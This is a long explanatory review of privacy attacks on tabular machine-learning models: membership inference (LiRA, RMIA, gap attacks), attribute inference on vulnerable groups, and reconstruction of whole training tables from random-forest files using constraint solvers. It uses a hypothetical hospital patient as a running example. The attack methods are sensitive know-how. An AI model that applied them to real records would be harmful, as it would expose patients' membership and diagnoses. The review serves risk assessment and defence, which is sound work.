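For several years, most of the evidence about membership leaks from tabular models came from three tables: Purchase-100 (shopping records), Texas-100 (hospital stays) and Adult (the older census table, with income as the label). Membership inference looked alarming on the first two and harmless on Adult, but both impressions are a poor guide to a model like the hospital's.

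### Two leaky benchmarks and a quiet one

*A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) collects published results on all three tables. Precision is the share of people flagged as members who really were members. Half the people in these tests were members, so guessing would score 50%.

| | Adult | Purchase-100 | Texas-100 |
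|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 2 | 100 | 100 |
| Generalisation gap in different papers | 0 to 6 points | 17 to 25 points | 29 to 47 points |
| Precision of the 2016 shadow-model attack | 50.3% | 73% | 69% |
| Members LiRA found at an FPR of 0.1% | – | 4.1% | 33.2% |

The number of labels explains part of the difference. *Demystifying Membership Inference Attacks in Machine Learning as a Service* (Truex, Liu and colleagues, 2018) divided the same shopping data into 10, 20, 50 and 100 types of shopper and attacked a decision tree trained on each version. The attack's accuracy rose from 82.3% with 10 labels to 95.7% with 100. With more labels, the model has to divide people into smaller groups, so each person has more influence on where the boundaries fall. With 10,000 shoppers and 100 labels, there are only about 100 shoppers per label.

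Shoppers of the same type in Purchase-100 also differ from one another much more than people in the same income group in Adult. The average spread of feature values within a label was 0.38 for Purchase-100 and 0.14 for Adult. Adding one more person to the training data changes a model less if the data already includes many similar people.

The 50.3% figure for Adult, by contrast, understates how much models trained on that table can leak, partly because it came from a weak attack on a single model that was not a decision tree and had a gap of only 0.6 points. Truex and colleagues ran a shadow-model attack on four types of model trained on Adult. The attack was right 50.2% of the time for logistic regression and for naive Bayes, 51.2% for a nearest-neighbour classifier, and 59.9% for a decision tree.

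Even so, the attack on the tree revealed little about any one person, because only 55.5% of the people it flagged as members were members (its precision). If half the people in the test were members, that precision and the attack's 59.9% accuracy imply that it flagged practically every member and about 80% of non-members.

### Nine more typical tables

Pêra and colleagues chose tables closer to those organisations use. Five of these tables have only two or three labels and fewer than 5,000 rows. The researchers trained six types of model on each table: naive Bayes, logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost and a small neural network. They gave half of each table to the attacker as background data and the rest to the model's owner, who trained on three quarters of that share and kept the remainder as non-members.

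The study used two shadow-model attacks, one based on predicted labels and the other on confidence scores, and two versions each of LiRA and RMIA. The shadow-model attacks used one shadow model, while the full versions of LiRA and RMIA used 256, or 64 on the three largest tables.

The table below shows full LiRA's results, averaged over the six model types. The last column gives the AUC of the gap attack, which flags as a training-set member everyone whose label the model predicts correctly. This AUC is ½ + gap/2, where the gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy, calculated from the figures Pêra and colleagues published.

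| Table | Rows | Labels | LiRA: AUC | LiRA: TPR at 1% FPR | Gap attack: AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 29,096 | 2 | 0.509 | 1.3% | 0.504 |
| Cirrhosis patients | 417 | 3 | 0.587 | 4.8% | 0.592 |
| Covid-19 patients | 2,671 | 3 | 0.482 | 1.4% | 0.565 |
| University dropouts | 4,423 | 3 | 0.591 | 2.4% | 0.552 |
| Gallstone patients | 318 | 2 | 0.516 | 2.9% | 0.585 |
| Lifestyles | 15,855 | 12 | 0.542 | 1.2% | 0.566 |
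| Locations | 5,010 | 30 | 0.583 | 2.5% | 0.688 |
| Shopping | 48,446 | 20 | 0.532 | 1.2% | 0.567 |
| School grades | 648 | 3 | 0.500 | 1.4% | 0.648 |

Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 and a TPR of 1%, so LiRA was only slightly better than guessing on most tables. RMIA did about as well. Its best average TPR was 8.5%, on the location data, but results there varied widely between model types.

LiRA and RMIA worked best on random forests, XGBoost and decision trees. For random forests and XGBoost, the median AUC was above 0.55. Naive Bayes, logistic regression and the neural network were the most resistant. Pêra and colleagues concluded that membership attacks perform poorly on tabular data, even when the model is overfitted.

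### When the simplest attack wins

The last column casts doubt on that conclusion. The gap attack, which needs no shadow models, had a higher AUC than LiRA on seven of the nine tables. For XGBoost, the median gap across the tables was 29.6 points, which gives the gap attack an AUC of 0.65.

Pêra and colleagues also found that simple attacks like this one outperformed the elaborate ones, especially against XGBoost, and warned that weak attacks can create a false sense of privacy. A much simpler method detected more leakage than their version of LiRA, so their LiRA results reflect how well that version worked and don't show that the models leaked almost nothing.

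As with the readmission model, though, the gap attack is of little use for identifying individual members. Against XGBoost on the school data, it would flag every member but also about 60% of non-members.

The shadow-model attack that used confidence scores had an average AUC below 0.5 on eight of the nine tables. On the shopping data its AUC was 0.424, in a test with about 6,000 non-members. In a test that large, random guessing would rarely give an AUC more than 0.01 away from 0.5. The attack apparently detected a real difference between members and non-members but ranked them in the wrong order. Reversing its ranking would have given an AUC of 0.576.

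It is less clear why LiRA did so badly. Pêra and colleagues suggest that the full attack needs many target records. Another possible reason is that LiRA fits a normal curve to each person's scores. A decision tree can return only a few different confidence scores, often including exactly 0 and 1, and a normal curve may describe these poorly.

Some of the tables were also too small for precise results. The gallstone table left about 40 non-members for the test, so a single false alarm would raise the FPR from 0 to 2.5%, and a TPR at an FPR of 1% means very little.

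The same problem affects Pêra and colleagues' finding that attacks often improve when the attacker's models are of a different type from the target. They tested this on the cirrhosis table with about 50 non-members, so chance alone could shift an AUC by 0.06. Truex and colleagues have better evidence for a more modest claim, that the attacker doesn't need to know the model type. Their attack on a decision tree trained on shopping data with 20 labels was right 89.0% of the time when the shadow model was also a tree, and it did just as well when the shadow model was a logistic regression.

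### Why trees leak more

Truex and colleagues attribute the difference between models to how much one person can change the decision boundary. Naive Bayes considers each feature separately. For the readmission model, it would estimate how common each postcode, age and HIV status is among readmitted patients and among other patients, then combine the results.

If 300 of the hospital's 2,000 readmitted patients live in N4, removing Ruth would lower the share from 15.00% to 14.96% (299 of 1,999). Only a very rare value could change an estimate by much. Naive Bayes never uses the fact that Ruth is the only patient with her combination of features.

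A decision tree does depend on combinations, so one unusual patient can cause it to grow a new branch.

Averaging many trees in a random forest doesn't hide Ruth, because most of the trees were trained on her row. Each tree usually trains on a sample of rows drawn with replacement, and any given row appears in about 63% of the samples. Suppose every tree trained on Ruth's row gives her readmission a confidence of 1.0, and every other tree gives it 0.1. The forest's score is then 0.63 × 1.0 + 0.37 × 0.1, or about 0.67, while a forest trained without her row would give 0.1.

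Boosted trees may fit hard-to-predict people like Ruth especially closely, because each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones. In Pêra and colleagues' tests, XGBoost predicted at least 99% of training labels correctly on eight of the nine tables, while Naive Bayes never exceeded 82%.

Logistic regression can leak more than its average when a table has many features relative to the number of people, because it can memorize the table. On the gallstone data, with 38 features and about 120 training patients, it correctly predicted the labels of all the training patients but only 85% of the other patients. On Purchase-100, which has 600 features, Truex and colleagues' attack on logistic regression was right 90.2% of the time.

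### Testing 73,600 combinations

An average over six types of model doesn't show how much the owner's choices matter within each type. Preen and Smith (2026), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, studied those choices for decision trees, random forests and XGBoost by varying settings such as tree depth, the number of trees and the minimum leaf size.

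The researchers used six mostly medical tables, each with a binary label. The tables included records of 1,776 intensive-care patients, 1,177 patients with heart failure, 583 people tested for liver disease, and 5,000 synthetic records modelled on visits to English emergency departments. They tested about 73,600 combinations of table, model type and settings. For each combination, they trained models on ten random splits of the data and attacked each model using LiRA with 100 shadow models. They gave the attacker ideal background data to estimate the worst case.

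Leakage ranged from almost none to almost complete. On three of the small medical tables, some random forests had attack AUCs close to 1.0. On a table of mammography results, the attack AUC stayed below about 0.53 for every decision tree and XGBoost model, and did not get much above 0.6 for any random forest.

The settings that leaked most on one table tended to leak most on the others. Preen and Smith measured this with Kendall's τ, a rank correlation. It is the share of pairs of settings that are in the same order on two tables, minus the share in opposite orders. The average τ between tables was 0.64 for decision trees, 0.72 for random forests and 0.67 for XGBoost. Ignoring ties, 0.72 means that about 86% of pairs were in the same order on both tables.

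### Rules for spotting risky settings

Because the rankings were similar, Preen and Smith could look for general rules. They used the intensive-care results to train a small decision tree that predicts whether a combination of settings will be among the riskiest 20%. Preen and Smith (2025) list all the rules in an earlier version of the paper. The main rules, translated into the values they tested, are as follows.

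| Model | High-risk combination |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | Depth limit of 10 or 20, leaves of five or fewer records allowed, and groups of ten or fewer allowed to split |
| Random forest | Depth limit of at least 5, at least 50 trees, and a random subset of features considered at each split |
| Random forest | 20 trees with a depth limit of 10 or 20, leaves of ten or fewer allowed, and every tree trained on the whole table |
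| XGBoost | Depth limit of at least 5, at least 15 trees, and very small leaves allowed |

Most of these settings let a model isolate small groups of people. It is less obvious why more trees in a forest should add to the risk. Preen and Smith attribute it to overfitting. Another possible explanation is that averaging more trees makes the forest's scores less noisy, so the difference between members and non-members is easier to detect.

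On the five tables not used to make the rules, the rules correctly classified 91% of settings for decision trees, 95% for random forests and 94% for XGBoost. Calling every setting low-risk would be right 80% of the time, so these figures make the rules look better than they are. The share of risky settings that the rules caught is a better measure, and it ranged from 78% to 98%, depending on the table and the type of model.

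Preen and Smith's rules also make Pêra and colleagues' results look more doubtful. The forests they trained without defences had depth limits of 6 to 10 and at least 100 trees. If each tree used a random sample of rows, as is the default in common software, then every forest meets one of the rules for high risk, and cautious settings can't explain why LiRA found so little leakage.

Avoiding the risky settings usually reduced model performance only slightly. For decision trees, the most accurate settings were low-risk on five of the six tables, and on the sixth, avoiding the risky settings lowered the model's AUC by 0.0011. For random forests on the "sick" table, avoiding them lowered the best model's AUC by 0.005 and the attack's AUC by 0.13.

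Preen and Smith also tried quick checks on finished models, looking for too many parameters for the number of records, outputs shared by only a few people, and predictions close to certainty. When a model failed all of these checks, LiRA almost always detected some leakage. But the checks missed about half of the models where LiRA detected leakage, so passing them doesn't show that a model is safe. The standard for leakage was low, since any result above zero counted.

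### Why so few results were significant

Preen and Smith also tested how often LiRA caught more members at a low FPR than guessing would. The improvement over guessing was statistically significant for only 451 of the 73,600 combinations at an FPR of 1%, and for 97 at 0.1%. They conclude that in the overwhelming majority of cases, they could not rule out that the attack did no better than guessing.

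This is weak evidence that the models were private. A test at the 95% confidence level can wrongly find a leak in up to 5% of cases where there is none, or about 3,700 combinations here. The total of 451 is well below that, which suggests the test rarely gives a positive result on tables this small. Even if all 583 people in the liver table had been non-members, an FPR of 0.1% would have allowed less than one false positive.

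Another of their measures gave nearly the opposite result. They ranked everyone by LiRA's membership score, then compared the share of true members at the top and bottom of the list. The difference between the top and bottom 1% or 2% was almost always significant, which shows that LiRA usually did better than guessing. But this measure counts success at recognising non-members as well as members, so it doesn't show that an attacker could confidently pick out members.

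### Is the generalisation gap a good guide?

Preen and Smith found that XGBoost settings with a larger generalisation gap nearly always leaked more. The rank correlation between the gap and the attack's AUC was 0.80, averaged over the six tables. Two cases from Pêra and colleagues seem to conflict with this. A random forest trained on the location data had a gap of 41% but a lower LiRA AUC than a model trained on the university data, which had a gap of 12.6%.

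The correlation of 0.80 comes from comparing different settings on the same table. The people, the labels and the attack stay the same, so a setting that lets the model memorize more tends to increase both the gap and the leak. Pêra and colleagues' examples compare different tables, where all three can change. The table with the larger average gap had the higher LiRA AUC in only 19 of the 36 pairs among their nine tables, about what chance would produce.

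The location example is also misleading. Pêra and colleagues' own accuracy figures put the forest's gap at 45 points, not 41, which is the gap for their XGBoost model. With a gap of 45 points, the gap attack has an AUC of 0.73, so the forest was leaking a good deal and LiRA failed to detect it.

On the university data, the gap attack would get an AUC of 0.56 against a forest with an accuracy gap of 12.7 points. LiRA did slightly better, at nearly 0.60, as expected of an attack that also uses confidence scores. A model can classify both Ruth and a similar patient outside the table correctly but be more confident about Ruth, and the accuracy gap doesn't measure that difference.

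The gap is therefore best used as a minimum estimate of leakage. If the hospital reduces its model's gap from 16 points to 2, it has weakened the gap attack, but a stronger attack might still do much better.

Test accuracy is a worse guide. Its rank correlation with the attack's AUC was only 0.27 in Preen and Smith's XGBoost results. They describe risk and accuracy as uncorrelated, though 0.27 is a weak positive relationship. A hospital that reports only that its model is 85% accurate on new patients gives almost no information about how much the model reveals about the patients it was trained on.

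### What a low average means for an attacker

The low averages are most convincing for Adult. It has many rows and only two labels, and the average gap was less than one point. LiRA and RMIA, in both versions, had AUCs between 0.506 and 0.511. The best average TPR at an FPR of 1% was 1.42%.

Suppose an attacker believes a person has a 10% chance of being in that table, and the attack then flags them. The probability rises to (0.10 × 0.0142)/(0.10 × 0.0142 + 0.90 × 0.01), or 13.6%. Such an attack would reveal very little about a typical person in a large table with few labels if the model fits its training data only loosely.

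The evidence doesn't support the same reassurance for small medical tables or deep forests. Preen and Smith found that both can leak heavily, and Pêra and colleagues' low averages come from attacks that often did worse than the simplest one available. Averages also don't show how exposed single-outs like Ruth are, which Pêra and colleagues tested separately.

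## Are some people in the table far more exposed than the average?

Suppose a researcher attacks a model trained on 1,000 patients, with another 1,000 people as non-members. Ten of the patients always score higher than every non-member, and the attack scores everybody else at random. The AUC is

(10 × 1 + 990 × 0.5) / 1,000 = 0.505.

In a test of this size, guessing would do at least that well about one time in three, so the researcher would probably conclude that the model leaks nothing. But an attacker who flagged only the highest scores could name ten patients with near certainty.

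The TPR at a low FPR is a better warning sign. At a threshold that wrongly flags one non-member in 1,000, the attack correctly flags about 11 patients, or 1.1% of members, while guessing would flag 0.1%. But testing a single model doesn't show how the risk is spread among patients. The attack might flag the same 11 patients every time the hospital retrains its model, or a different 11 each time, so that every patient runs a risk of about 1%.

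### An AUC for each patient

To tell these cases apart, Knolle, Menten and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate privacy risks from medical AI*, trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. For any one record, about 100 models had trained on it and 100 had not. They converted the confidence scores as LiRA does, and calculated an AUC for that record alone. This is the chance that a model trained on the record gives it a higher score than a model trained without it. If both sets of scores follow normal curves,

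AUC = Φ((μ₁ − μ₀) / √(σ₁² + σ₀²)),

where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation for models trained with the record, and μ₀ and σ₀ are those for models trained without it.

In the earlier LiRA example, Ruth's scores had a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5 with her row in the training data, and a mean and standard deviation of 1.0 without it. Her AUC is Φ(2.0/1.118), or 0.96. The 34-year-old from N7 had a mean score of 3.2 with their row and 3.0 without it, and a standard deviation of 0.6 in both cases, which gives an AUC of 0.59.

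Knolle and colleagues describe an AUC of 0.95 or more as near-perfect, which slightly overstates the attack's accuracy. If the AUC is 0.95 and the two curves are equally wide, an attacker who accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm will recognise the person as a member only half the time.

### What the medical data showed

The study used seven datasets. Five contain images: two of chest X-rays, and one each of skin photographs, retinal scans and mammograms. One contains electrocardiograms (ECGs). Only one is a table, which covers 418,007 emergency visits by 201,213 patients and has 64 features. A neural network uses these features to predict whether the hospital will admit the patient.

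In all seven, Knolle and colleagues found a small group of highly exposed patients, even though they had taken steps to prevent overfitting and the AUC across all records was close to that of random guessing. "Privacy that only works on average has little meaning," Moritz Knolle says in Physics World's *Privacy risks from medical AI are greater than previously thought*.

The clearest counts come from the 16,523 skin photographs, where larger models exposed many more people.

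| Model trained on skin photographs | Share of people with an AUC of 0.95 or more |
|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | none |
| Larger convolutional network | 1 in 10,000 |
| Vision transformer, small images | 1 in 1,000 |
| Vision transformer, larger images | 1 in 10 |

These shares don't apply to tables. The network trained on the emergency table had about 1.5 million parameters, the same as the small network that exposed nobody at this level in the skin data.

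Knolle and colleagues blanked out all but 20 of the 64 features in the emergency table, leaving age, sex, vital signs and the patient's main complaints. The attack became weaker overall, but some patients still had high AUCs. Somebody who knew Ruth well, or had seen her triage notes, might therefore be able to carry out the attack without her full record.

A patient's score in this study is the highest AUC among their records, because recognising one record is enough to reveal the patient. Taking the highest of several estimates inflates the score slightly, but not enough to turn 0.5 into 0.95. With 100 models on each side, an unexposed record's AUC would typically be off by about 0.04, and the emergency patients had only about two records each.

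Knolle and colleagues then looked at who was in the riskiest 1% of emergency records. Patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes, were 126% more common there than in the whole table. Black patients were 31% more common, and patients with cancer 18%. About 2.3% of Medicaid records were therefore in the riskiest group, compared with 1% of all records.

Across the datasets, the most over-represented groups usually made up less than 20% of the records. Group size explained only part of the over-representation, since the correlation between the two was weak to moderate.

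Using a neural network probably made the emergency table look safer than some other models would have. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) used the same source of emergency records to test whether training on a patient's data changed the model's predictions about that patient. The change was statistically significant for 93.53% of training records with a random forest, 3.61% with a neural network and 0.77% with logistic regression.

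The researchers got the 93.53% figure for the forest by comparing 100 models trained with each patient against 100 trained without them. An attacker sees only the hospital's one model, so they couldn't necessarily identify that many patients. A shift of half a standard deviation would be easy to detect with 200 models, but would give the attacker an AUC of only 0.64. Still, the result shows that a forest can keep a trace of nearly every patient, in addition to whatever it keeps about a few unusual ones.

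### Why a rare record pulls the model towards itself

A single leaf of a decision tree is enough to show the effect. Suppose a leaf contains n patients and a share p of them went back to hospital. The tree's confidence in readmission is p. Now add a patient who also went back. The confidence becomes (np + 1)/(n + 1), a rise of

(1 − p) / (n + 1).

| Other patients in the leaf | Readmitted | Confidence without the new patient | Confidence with the new patient |
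|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 30 | 0.303 | 0.310 |
| 9 | 3 | 0.333 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |

The rise is large when Ruth has few similar patients (a small n) and her outcome is also unusual among them (a small p). If every other elderly patient in her leaf had gone back to hospital, p would be 1, and adding her would change nothing, however rare her combination of features.

A real tree may go further and put a surprising patient in a leaf of her own, as it did with Ruth. Neural networks also have little evidence about a rare kind of patient beyond the few examples they trained on.

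A hospital can't always avoid this by choosing a model that ignores rare cases. In theoretical work cited by Knolle and colleagues, Feldman argued that when a population contains many rare types, a model has to fit its few examples of each type to predict as well as possible for new people. If the next 91-year-old woman from N4 resembles Ruth, a model that has memorized Ruth's outcome can predict hers better. Knolle and colleagues conclude that some trade-off between privacy and performance is inevitable, particularly for rare diseases.

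### Do attacks catch single-outs?

To test single-outs directly, Pêra and colleagues trained XGBoost on three of their tables, chose quasi-identifiers for each, and counted how many of the single-outs in the training data each attack flagged. The numbers of members tested below are estimates based on how they split the data.

| | Covid-19 patients | University dropouts | Lifestyles |
|---|---|---|---|
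| Members tested | about 334 | about 553 | about 1,982 |
| Single-outs | 330 | 8 | 1,856 |
| Shadow-model attack, labels | 99.7% | 62.5% | 74.3% |
| Shadow-model attack, confidence scores | 76.7% | 62.5% | 57.8% |
| LiRA, full | 52.4% | 87.5% | 68.6% |
| LiRA, offline | 62.4% | 62.5% | 58.1% |
| RMIA, full | 43.3% | 100% | 100% |
| RMIA, offline | 60.9% | 100% | 99.7% |

The results from Pêra and colleagues don't establish their conclusion that even attacks that perform poorly overall can expose a large share of single-outs. All the single-outs they scored were members, and they give no threshold or false positive rate for the table, so a high percentage could come from an attack that flags nearly everyone as a member.

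Other figures from the study suggest that this happened in at least some cases. On the Covid data, XGBoost predicted the right label for 99.7% of training patients and 69% of other patients. The gap attack would therefore flag 99.7% of members, but also 69% of non-members. The label-based attack also caught 99.7% of single-outs.

RMIA's 100% on the lifestyles table looks no better. When an attack flags every member, any non-member it leaves unflagged scores below all the members, so the share of non-members left unflagged can't exceed the AUC. RMIA's average AUC on this table was 0.52. If its AUC against XGBoost was similar, it wrongly flagged at least 44% of non-members, even after allowing for the few members who weren't single-outs.

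The single-outs also have almost no comparison group. The Covid quasi-identifiers included the date of the first positive test and the number of days in hospital, which made almost every patient unique. About 99% of the Covid members tested were single-outs, as were about 94% of those in the lifestyles table, so the percentages in those columns are close to the attack's TPR for all members tested.

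Single-outs were unusual only among the university students, and there were eight of them. RMIA flagged all eight, but an attack that flagged 80% of people at random would also flag all eight about one time in six.

A fairer test would compare single-outs in the training data with those outside it, at the same threshold. If an attack flagged 30% of the first group and 1% of the second, it would be a real danger to people like Ruth. If it flagged 100% and 95%, an attacker would learn almost nothing from a flag.

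Counting single-outs can also overlook people who are at risk. If Ruth had four similar stays in the table, her combination of quasi-identifiers would appear four times and she wouldn't be a single-out, even though all four rows were hers. Knolle and colleagues found in early experiments that splitting the data by record underestimated the risk to patients with several similar records, because some of a patient's rows could remain in the training data of the "without" models. They kept each patient's records together to avoid this.

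### The same person in a different table

Ruth's exposure depends on who else is in the table. If it included five more women in their nineties from N4, the model would have other records of patients like her to learn from.

The usual way to test one record doesn't account for this. Researchers draw many tables from a larger pool, add the record to half of them, train a model on each table and measure how well the attack can tell which models were trained with the record. Guépin, Krco and colleagues (2024) argue in *Lost in the Averages* that this measures Ruth's average risk across tables the hospital might have had, when what matters is her risk in the table it actually used.

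Suppose the attack's AUC for a patient would be 0.95 in a table with no similar patients and 0.60 in a table with several, and that one in five possible tables has none. The usual test would average these to about 0.67. If the hospital's real table has no similar patients, the test badly underestimates her risk.

Guépin and colleagues propose keeping the real table fixed. Half the models train on it unchanged, and the other half train on a copy in which another person's record replaces Ruth's. The models otherwise differ only in their random starting weights.

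They compared the two tests using LiRA on neural networks trained on 2,000 records from Adult, and called a record high-risk if its AUC was above 0.8. The usual test missed every record that was high-risk in the fixed table. When they judged risk by the TPR at an FPR of 30%, it missed 58%. They also tested Synthpop, which produces artificial records from real ones, with a table of 1,000 people, and the usual test missed 94% of the records that were high-risk by AUC.

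These miss rates make the difference between the two tests look larger than it was for most people. A record counts as missed even if its AUC is 0.81 in one test and 0.79 in the other. The typical difference in AUC was 0.05 for the Adult classifier and 0.07 for Synthpop. With Synthpop, though, it exceeded 0.1 for 15% of records and reached 0.26.

Guépin and colleagues present evidence that the usual test gives roughly the mean of a person's risks across possible tables, so it must also overstate some people's risk in the real table. The miss rate doesn't count these people. So the test may be about right for the table as a whole but wrong about Ruth.

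The patient scores from Knolle and colleagues have the same limitation, because they trained each of their 200 models on a different random half of the patients. This limitation may matter less in a table with hundreds of thousands of rows. Guépin and colleagues suspect that it matters most in small tables, since an outlier in one small sample may have several near neighbours in another.

Holding the table fixed also shows how much an attacker gains from knowing the other people's records. Against Synthpop, the average AUC rose from 0.60 to 0.79 when the attacker knew every other record but not whether the target's was included. In the usual test, a similarly well-informed attacker reached only 0.64. Few outsiders would know that much, but the hospital does, and can use that knowledge to check its own model.

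### Attribute attacks on vulnerable groups

Attribute inference also works better on some people than on others. In their 2025 study of targeted attacks, Kabir and colleagues argued that an attack with mediocre results across a whole table can still do very well on some groups, because its poor results on others bring down the average. An attacker who could identify the vulnerable groups could make guesses about only those people.

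The researchers had already found that attacks work better when the sensitive attribute and the label are strongly correlated. To see whether this also applied within groups, they made nine versions of Census19, raising the correlation between marital status and income for women while lowering it for men. CSMIA and LOMIA did better on whichever sex had the stronger correlation.

An outsider can't calculate these correlations without knowing who is married, so Kabir and colleagues estimated them from the model's confidence scores, using a measure called angular difference.

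1. Take the people in one group, such as an occupation, and query the model about each person twice, once as married and once as single.
2. Plot each person as a point, with the confidence for "married" on one axis and the confidence for "single" on the other.
3. Fit one line through the points for people the model labels as high earners, and another through the points for people it labels as low earners.
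4. Measure the angle between the lines.

If marital status does not affect the model's predictions, the two confidences are equal for everyone and both lines run along the diagonal, so the angle is zero. If the model has learned that high earners are usually married, it is more confident when a high earner is entered as married and when a low earner is entered as single, so the lines point in different directions.

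The attacker ranks the groups by angle and attacks the highest-ranked ones. Kabir and colleagues targeted groups defined by a single feature, and also narrower groups nested within them. Both methods were substantially more accurate than attacking everyone and needed far fewer queries.

The angle finds groups in which income predicts marital status well. That helps an attacker who has no data, but it isn't a sign that the model has memorised anyone in those groups.

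### From groups to single records

A neighbour interested only in Ruth has no group to analyse. For the 2026 study, Kabir and colleagues built a tool called NeighVE, which creates a group of artificial neighbours by changing some of the target's non-sensitive features. It queries the model about each of them with every possible sensitive value and calculates the angular difference. A large angular difference suggests that a guess about the target is likely to be right.

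They ranked everyone in Adult this way, with marital status as the sensitive attribute. In the quarter with the widest angles, CSMIA correctly guessed marital status for 83.45% of people and LOMIA for 83.54%. In the 2025 study, the same attacks were correct for about 70% of people in the whole table, so the ranking picks out people whose status is easier to guess.

Guessing from income alone does at least as well. High earners made up about a quarter of Mehnaz and colleagues' version of the Adult dataset, and an attacker who guessed that they were all married would be right for 86.2% of them, without querying the model.

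Kabir and colleagues then looked for what the exposed people had in common. They defined a person's neighbourhood as the people with the same label and similar non-sensitive features. Neighbourhood similarity is the share of those neighbours who have the same sensitive value as the person. It tended to be high for people whose sensitive value the attack inferred correctly, and much lower for those it got wrong. The pattern held across datasets, types of model and attacks.

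### Opposite people at risk

Membership attacks and these attribute attacks could expose different women in the hospital's table. The first tend to succeed on people who are unlike everyone else, and the second on people who are like their neighbours.

| | Ruth | 34-year-old patient |
|---|---|---|
| Similar patients in the table | few | many |
| HIV status of most similar patients | negative | negative |
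| Her own HIV status | positive | negative |
| Membership attack | likely to succeed | likely to fail |
| Attribute guess that follows the neighbours | negative (wrong) | negative (right) |

The correct guess about the younger woman reveals only that she lacks a condition that most people lack. Ruth's diagnosis stays hidden because she differs from the people around her.

A typical person's sensitive value is easier to guess when it is common among similar people. If most 58-year-old men from N4 in the table had HIV, an attacker who guessed that any one of them had it would probably be right. Adding more such men to the table would make each man's membership harder to detect but would not protect his diagnosis.

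The contrast applies to attacks that follow general patterns. An attack that exploited memorised values could work best on unusual people, such as Ruth, whom the tree isolates by her HIV status. A person can therefore be exposed to both attacks, and a low neighbourhood similarity does not guarantee safety.

### How much of this is imputation?

Most of the extra accuracy on Adult looks like imputation. Neighbourhood similarity can be calculated from the table without training a model. An attacker who had the table's other records could guess each person's marital status by taking the most common value among that person's neighbours. Because there are two possible values, the guess is right whenever more than half the neighbours share the person's status. The people Kabir and colleagues identify as vulnerable are therefore largely those for whom imputation would work.

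They reach a similar conclusion, that the risk comes mainly from the data and depends little on the model or the attack. Their defence, VESL, aims to make attacks no more effective than imputation, which would leave these people's attributes just as easy to guess from general statistics.

The model can still help an attacker who has no records. With NeighVE, they can pick out the more reliable guesses, and they may act on a guess that is right 83% of the time but ignore one that is right only 70%. An attacker with good data can do the same with an imputation model, which also gives a probability with each guess.

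Applying the same ranking to people outside the training table would show whether any of that 83% depends on the model having trained on a person's record.

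## What can be recovered from the model file itself?

Most attacks described so far only query the model. A partner who has the hospital's model file can also inspect it. The file of a decision tree or random forest often shows how many training patients with each label reached each leaf. The model calculates its confidence scores from these counts, and scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, makes them available by default. In the 2015 marriage survey, such counts improved an attribute attack on a single tree. With several trees, an attacker may be able to work out the whole training table.

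### Counts as clues

Suppose the hospital trains a tiny forest on four patients with two yes-or-no features, being over 70 and having HIV. The forest has two trees, each with one split and trained on all four patients. The file contains these counts.

| Tree | Leaf | Readmitted | Not readmitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Over 70 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 70 or under | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | HIV positive | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | HIV negative | 1 | 2 |

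There are 330 possible tables of four patients, ignoring row order. The first tree fixes everyone's age group and outcome, which leaves 12. The second tree shows that only one patient has HIV and that this patient was readmitted. Both readmitted patients were over 70, so the patient with HIV must be over 70 too, which leaves only one possible table.

| Over 70 | HIV positive | Readmitted |
|---|---|---|
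| yes | yes | yes |
| yes | no | yes |
| yes | no | no |
| no | no | no |

The counts would be less informative if only one of the two readmitted patients were over 70. The second tree would still show that one of them had HIV, but not which one. A third tree that split on both age and HIV status would identify the patient. Matching patients across trees is the main difficulty in a real forest, which may have 100 trees.

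### Solving for the whole table

*Trained Random Forests Completely Reveal your Dataset* (Ferry, Fukasawa and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full demonstration of this attack. The attacker has the model file, knows the number of training records and the possible values of each feature, and looks for a table that meets three conditions.

1. Every row ends up in exactly one leaf of each tree.
2. Each row's features match all the splits on the way to its leaf.
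3. The number of rows with each label in each leaf matches the count in the file.

A constraint solver tackles puzzles of this kind by trying a value, working out what else must follow, and backtracking when it reaches a contradiction. Ferry and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every forest. But a free solver from Google was fast enough for most of the forests they tried.

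The three conditions assume that every tree trains on the whole table. Many random forests use bootstrap sampling instead, so Ruth's row might count twice in one tree and not at all in the next. The file doesn't show which rows each tree used, and the solver has to guess. In a table of N records, the probability that a record appears b times in a tree's sample is

p_b = C(N, b) × (1/N)^b × (1 − 1/N)^(N−b),

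where C(N, b) is the number of ways to choose b draws out of N. With 100 records, a given record has a 37% chance of not appearing, a 37% chance of appearing once and an 18% chance of appearing twice. Many tables may now fit the counts, so the solver looks for the most likely one. It multiplies these probabilities over all records and trees, and searches for the table with the highest product.

### How much of the table came back

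Ferry and colleagues took random samples of 100 people from Adult, from a table of credit-card customers in Taiwan, and from COMPAS, a table of criminal offenders in Florida. They converted every feature to yes-or-no form, which gave 15 to 22 features per table, and trained forests of 1 to 100 trees. To measure the error, they paired each reconstructed row with a real one in the way that minimized the total number of differences, then calculated the share of values that differed.

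For the deepest forests trained without bootstrap sampling, the attack's error fell to zero on all three tables. With bootstrap sampling, the attack recovered about 90–95% of the data, and adding more trees eventually stopped improving recovery.

The result with bootstrap sampling is less impressive than it sounds. Gorgé, Ferry and colleagues (2025), in *Training Set Reconstruction from Differentially Private Forests*, used the same three tables and found that random guesses were right for 74–79% of values, partly because guessed rows were paired with similar real ones. An attacker who knew the population's statistics could guess better. And if the errors fell at random, recovering 90–95% of values in a table with 20 features would mean that only 12–36% of rows were completely correct. The result without bootstrap sampling is stronger, because guessing from statistics would not reproduce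 100 rows exactly.

Ferry and colleagues also tested why bootstrap sampling protects the data. They gave their attack the best possible guess of how often each record reached each leaf, and counted as wrong every value the trees did not determine. The error in the recovered data was still close to zero, so bootstrap sampling protects the data mainly by hiding which records each tree used.

### Larger tables and other limits

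Without bootstrap sampling, the attack also worked on larger samples. This table shows the largest sample from each dataset, using forests of 100 trees with no depth limit.

| | People | Generalisation gap | Reconstruction error | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 1,500 | 5.4 points | 0.0 | 2.0 hours |
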